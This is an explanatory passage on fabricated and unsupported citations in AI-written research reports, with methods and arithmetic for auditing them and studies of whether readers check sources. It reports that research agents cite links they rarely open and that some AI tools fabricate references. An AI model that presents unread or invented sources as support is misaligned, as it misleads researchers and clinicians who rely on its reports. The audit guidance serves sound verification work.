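In a milder case, the US National Academies delayed a report on corrections and retractions by five days in November 2026 because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. According to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), a new check of every citation confirmed that the publications were real and supported the text. A citation check earlier in the year had evidently missed the wrong names, though these errors would not have stopped a reader from finding the sources.

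### What publishers, indexes and archives do

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. This does not prove that they ignored the problem, since many publishers probably first learned of it from the audit.

A publisher can know about fabricated references and still respond slowly. In November 2025, a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published an article criticising websites where readers comment on published papers. Commenters on one of those sites soon reported five references that did not seem to exist. The article also cited a nonexistent *Nature* paper attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had not updated the article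 a year after publication.

Taylor & Francis acted faster in a case outside medicine. By November 2026, it had retracted an editorial from that May after the journal's editors could not explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

Indexes mostly act on whole journals. The US National Library of Medicine has stopped adding new articles from *Scientific Reports* to MEDLINE, the curated part of PubMed, while it reviews the journal. Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026) quotes the journal's chief editor as linking the review to the journal's rapid growth. A system that searches only MEDLINE would now miss new papers from that journal, whatever their quality. The Lancet team recommends a more precise approach, labeling each paper's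 record to show whether its references are reliable. They also want research-integrity databases to list fabricated references as a separate category, so that programs can check for them as they now check for retractions.

The team mainly recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to match 4.9% of references, or two or three in a paper with 50, and nearly all of those would be real. After the cleaning step, the figure fell to less than one per paper. If the true rate is 0.27%, most of the remaining flags would still be false alarms, so a journal should not reject papers automatically, but an editor could easily look up one reference by hand.

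The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the preprint server arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors.

There is little evidence yet that these measures work. The rate in the Lancet audit was still rising in early 2026, from 51.3 to 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so recent measures would not have affected those figures. A later fall would also be hard to interpret, because models with web search now seldom invent papers, and the rate might drop without any help from publishers. A publisher could isolate the effect of reference checks by introducing them at some of its journals first and comparing those journals with the rest over the same months.

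## How researchers audit a report

An AI-written evidence synthesis can easily contain more citations than its user has time to check. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, Ai2's research assistant, and found that they ran from 1,500 to 4,000 words and tended to cite the same papers repeatedly. An auditor therefore has to decide what to check first. A sensible order starts with what a program can do in minutes, then spends human time where an error would do the most damage:

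1. Run the mechanical checks on every reference.
2. Rank the claims by how much the conclusion depends on them.
3. Read the sources of the top claims in full.
4. Check a random sample of the other citations.
5. Test for omissions.
6. Record the result.

### Mechanical checks

A program looks up each reference, confirms that the identifier leads to the named paper, searches the paper for any quotation, and lists the sentences that have no citation. It should also check every paper against a database of retractions, because asking the AI tool about them is unreliable. Labenbacher and colleagues found that most of the freely available tools they tested gave wrong or incomplete answers when asked directly about an article's retraction status. OpenEvidence, the medical question-answering tool, gave good overviews of topics but was poor at identifying retracted articles.

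Good systems now pass most of these checks. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not assess whether the papers supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 evaluations, also reports no fabricated citations, but it reports errors of interpretation where the citation was accurate. An auditor checking a tool like this will probably find little in the first step and should spend most of their time on the later ones.

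### Ranking the claims

To find out how much a conclusion depends on a claim, an auditor can remove the claim and see whether the conclusion still holds. Meta-analysts do this routinely by leaving out one study at a time. It is also worth reversing each result, because a system may have entered it the wrong way round. In the example of the imaginary drug D, three trials gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96), which suggested a benefit:

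| Trial | Pooled risk ratio without it | Pooled risk ratio with its result reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 (0.78 to 1.11) | 1.10 (0.96 to 1.25) |
| 2 | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.95) | 0.92 (0.81 to 1.05) |
| 3 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.94) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) |

The auditor checks Trial 1 first, because the conclusion fails without it. Removing Trial 2 doesn't overturn the conclusion, but reversing its result does. Trial 3 can be checked last, because the benefit remains whether the auditor removes the trial or reverses its result.

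Most reports contain no such calculation, but the auditor can ask the same two questions about a sentence. Some claims, such as a dose that a doctor might copy, deserve a high rank even if the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Claims that Asta labels "LLM memory", because it wrote them without a relevant passage, are also an obvious place to look.

### Reading the key sources in full

The model that wrote the report may not have opened the papers it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often five research systems opened the links they cited. Depending on the dataset, OpenAI's Sol opened 16–30% of its cited links and OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1–3.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2–2.3%. The fifth system, DR Tulu, used its browsing tool five times in the whole study.

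These systems cited mostly from search results, which can include text from the page. A claim based on such an excerpt may well be right, but the excerpt may omit a restriction that appears only in the methods section, such as that the drug D trial enrolled only patients with severe disease.

The auditor should open the published version and write down the patients, the comparison, the time point and the main result before looking at the report's claim again. EviSearch's verifier follows the same order.

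### The arithmetic of sampling

If a share p of citations is unsupported and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% unsupported and 20 checks, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. More than a third of such audits would therefore find nothing wrong. The number of checks needed rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Unsupported citations | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
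|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

An error rate of 5% is realistic for some tasks. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reported that 5.2% of the data points GPT-4o extracted from studies were completely false. False values were more common for items the source study had not reported, so an auditor could sample those items separately.

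By the same formula, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 random checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If the 60 checks find three errors, the best estimate of the rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

The formula assumes a very long list of citations. A shorter list needs fewer checks, because each check leaves fewer citations to sample from. If ten of a report's 200 citations are unsupported, 51 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if a sample of 60 from a list of 200 contains no unsupported citations, there could still be about eight among the other 140.

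It also assumes that the auditor recognises every unsupported citation. Someone who spots only 80% of them needs 74 checks instead of 59.

### How to draw the sample

Because errors cluster, an auditor is more likely to find them by checking citations at random across the report than by checking one or two sections thoroughly, though checking whole sections means opening fewer papers. Suppose the 200 citations fall into 20 sections of ten, and all ten errors are in one section. An auditor who checks all 20 citations in two sections has a 10% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 66% for 20 citations chosen at random from the whole report.

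*Molecular Docking of Natural Products*, a review of studies that predict how molecules bind to proteins, reports a sample audit. An AI system had classified 80 papers on seven criteria, and a person rechecked 20 of them chosen at random. The two sets of decisions matched in 135 of 140 cases, or 96.4%. The five disagreements were in three papers, so the sample is less informative than 140 independent decisions would be. Of the 20 papers, 15% had at least one disagreement, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 38%.

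In every disagreement, the AI had left the question open and the person had answered "no". The reviewers could therefore correct most errors of this kind by rechecking every item the AI left open. Using the sample to guide these corrections is more useful than quoting the agreement rate.

Random sampling is a poor way to find one particular error. If the conclusion depends on a single citation out of 200, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 has a 30% chance. The sample could contain no errors, and the report's true error rate could be very low, even if the main recommendation is wrong. The auditor therefore reads the sources for the most important claims before checking a random sample.

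### Omissions and the audit record

To test for omissions, the auditor checks whether the report includes studies that certainly belong in it, runs a second search using a different method to estimate how many studies both searches missed, and reviews a sample of the exclusion log if there is one. A long reference list doesn't show that the report missed little. The Asta study found no relationship between the number of relevant papers a search retrieved and the number the report cited. For half the questions, the report cited more papers than the search had classified as relevant, so some of the cited papers must have come from outside that group.

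An audit is of little use to the next reader unless the auditor writes it down. For the claim about drug D, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Drug D cut relapse by 30% in adults at 12 months |
| Reason for the check | The main conclusion depends on it |
| Source | Published trial, full text, with the date of access |
| Passage | Relapse fell by 30% in severe disease at 6 months |
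| Verdict | Unsupported: wrong patients and wrong time |
| Action | Claim corrected and conclusion reassessed |

The record should also name the auditor and the version of the report. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers about how they use language models for literature reviews. The researchers had no lasting record of which outputs they had verified or how. They also found that a model sometimes moved citations to different statements when it rewrote the text. Any sentence that changes after the audit therefore needs another check.

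### Whether people check citations

Most readers don't audit what they read, and citations may make them more trusting. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public put questions to a chatbot and rate each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with links from other people's questions.

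Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links most. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Checking seems to have meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer people may have read a source.

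People who checked also trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading to checking. That is plausible, but seeing an irrelevant web address could equally have caused the doubt. The participants were also paid two dollars to ask questions and had little at stake.

Researchers have more reason to be careful, but they don't seem to spend long checking reports. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta's users. The median session with the report-writing tool lasted 8 minutes, and the tool typically took just over 2 minutes to respond. That leaves about 6 minutes for reading, or about 1,200 words at 200 words a minute, which is less than the shortest report in the other Asta study. Session length understates the total effort, because users return to their reports later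 and experienced users engage more with the citations, but it still leaves little time for opening the cited papers.

*GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references. Of 94 authors, 41.5% said they copied reference details without checking them, and 17.3% of 75 AI users said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among 30 peer reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. People may be reluctant to admit such habits, so the true figures could be higher.

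*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that sets each claim in an answer beside the matching evidence and shows what the answer left out. In a test, 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written drafts with this interface and with an ordinary one that linked sentences to source text. Their average trust in the model was lower with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of the draft (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no changes).

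Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people continued to rely on the model despite trusting it less. Their measure does not fully support this, because someone who checks every claim and finds them all correct would also leave the draft unchanged. One participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the answers. More than half of the participants blamed a lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task. The interface was also harder to use, and some found it cluttered.

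### Judging a text by how it reads

A reader who doesn't open the source has to judge the claim from the text alone. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants gave similar ratings to answers written by doctors and to AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate.

Medical training may not help readers much in detecting false claims. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey of 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four abstracts written by GPT-5, half of them accurate and half containing deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. They gave both kinds similar scores for accuracy, structure and grammar.

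Yesil concludes that doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. But the gap was 20 percentage points, so they may have had some ability to tell the two apart, though 80 ratings are too few to be sure. Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to intend to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, and a ratio of 1 would mean they had no such ability. They also reported what they would do, not what they did with patients. Even if they could sometimes tell the difference, more than half of the false abstracts would have influenced care.

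### The cost in time

*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few measurements of how long checking takes. Two experts evaluated 25 AI answers to background questions, such as how a disease develops without treatment. Each answer took between 10 and 60 minutes to evaluate.

That is the time per answer, not per citation, and most of the answers had no citations because the models dated from about 2023. The experts could also compare each answer with a human-written one from a systematic review, which an auditor with a new question cannot do. One answer took extra work because it cited three papers that the experts could not find in PubMed. A research librarian searched other databases before the experts classed the papers as fabricated.

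Nogueira and colleagues interviewed eight researchers who were early adopters and found that they checked repeatedly. They confirmed that the papers were relevant, then that the summaries were accurate, and then that the final wording had not changed the meaning. They often used a separate tool for each step, and one copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar by hand. The sample is too small to show how common repeated checking is, but it seems hard to avoid when a model can introduce an error at each stage.

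Whether AI saves time overall depends on how long the work would take by hand. Suppose a report has 200 citations, and an auditor needs 45 minutes to read each of five key papers, 5 minutes to check any other citation, and two hours for a second search. Including the search, the audit would take about 22 hours if the auditor checked every citation, or 10 hours if they checked the five key papers and a random sample of 51 others. Either audit would leave time saved if writing the report by hand took 40 hours. If it took 15, only the shorter audit would, and correcting the errors could take up the five hours saved.

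These figures are invented, and Hempel and colleagues' study didn't time people doing the same work. But the figures illustrate why it is misleading to claim that a model does a week's work in minutes. A person who writes a review reads the sources along the way. With an AI report, much of that reading happens during the audit, so the time reliably saved is in searching, drafting and formatting. Even a 22-hour audit would be much shorter than a full systematic review, but auditing a chatbot's report doesn't turn it into a systematic review.

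### Human and AI checkers on the same citations

Automated checking could further reduce the work if people only had to read what the program flagged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide data for testing this idea in *Human-AI Agreement in Citation Validation of an AI-Generated Subspecialty Anesthesiology Knowledge Base*. An AI checker and a human specialist each rated 570 citations that OpenEvidence had generated for a bilingual teaching resource. They gave each citation a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, based on whether the article existed and was relevant, and whether the science and the translation were accurate.

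When the researchers counted conditional passes as passes, the AI and the human checkers agreed on 85.8% of citations. This was hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.06), because both passed most citations. The human checkers failed 74 citations. The published totals imply that the AI failed 17, only five of which the human checkers also failed.

A more cautious rule would flag the AI's conditional passes as well:

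| What a person would read | Citations to read | Human fails among them, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's fails | 17 | 5 |
| The AI's fails and conditional passes | 274 | 46 |
| 274 citations chosen at random | 274 | About 36 |

The cautious rule required people to read nearly half of the citations and still missed 28 that they would have failed. It found only about ten more failing citations than random selection would have.

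However, the human verdicts may be wrong. Each citation had only one human checker, and different people covered different subspecialties, so a strict checker would look the same as a subspecialty with bad citations. Agreement was lowest on relevance (57%), which is partly a matter of opinion. When the AI reassessed a subset that included all 17 of its fails, it failed only 12 of them again.

### Checking everything or only what a program flags

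These results favour full human verification. People rejected 28 (9.5%) of the 296 citations that the cautious rule left unflagged, and a team that read only the flagged citations would have published all 28. A well-calibrated verifier can limit the share of errors it misses, but only if the new errors resemble the ones used to set its threshold. Cochrane and its partner organisations also hold authors responsible for the whole text, including the sentences that no program flagged.

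However, people are slow and inconsistent, and they may skim when they have 200 similar citations to read. Automated flags can make an otherwise impossible job manageable, as Med-V1's did for tens of thousands of guideline statements. SourceCheckup matched the consensus of three doctors slightly more often than the doctors matched one another. Everything PR News uses this result to argue that programs are already better judges than people, but it doesn't show that SourceCheckup beats the average doctor. A consensus removes some individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably also match it more often than they match a colleague.

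Full verification seems easier to justify for a clinical guideline, at least for every claim behind a recommendation, because an extra day of checking is minor compared with the harm of a wrong dose. Requiring a full check of a background summary may mean that nobody does one, and reading just the flagged citations is much better than checking nothing.

Anyone who relies on flags should test them by checking a random sample of the unflagged citations. In the anaesthesiology data, a sample of 30 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 28 failures. Finding one would have been a good reason to read the rest.
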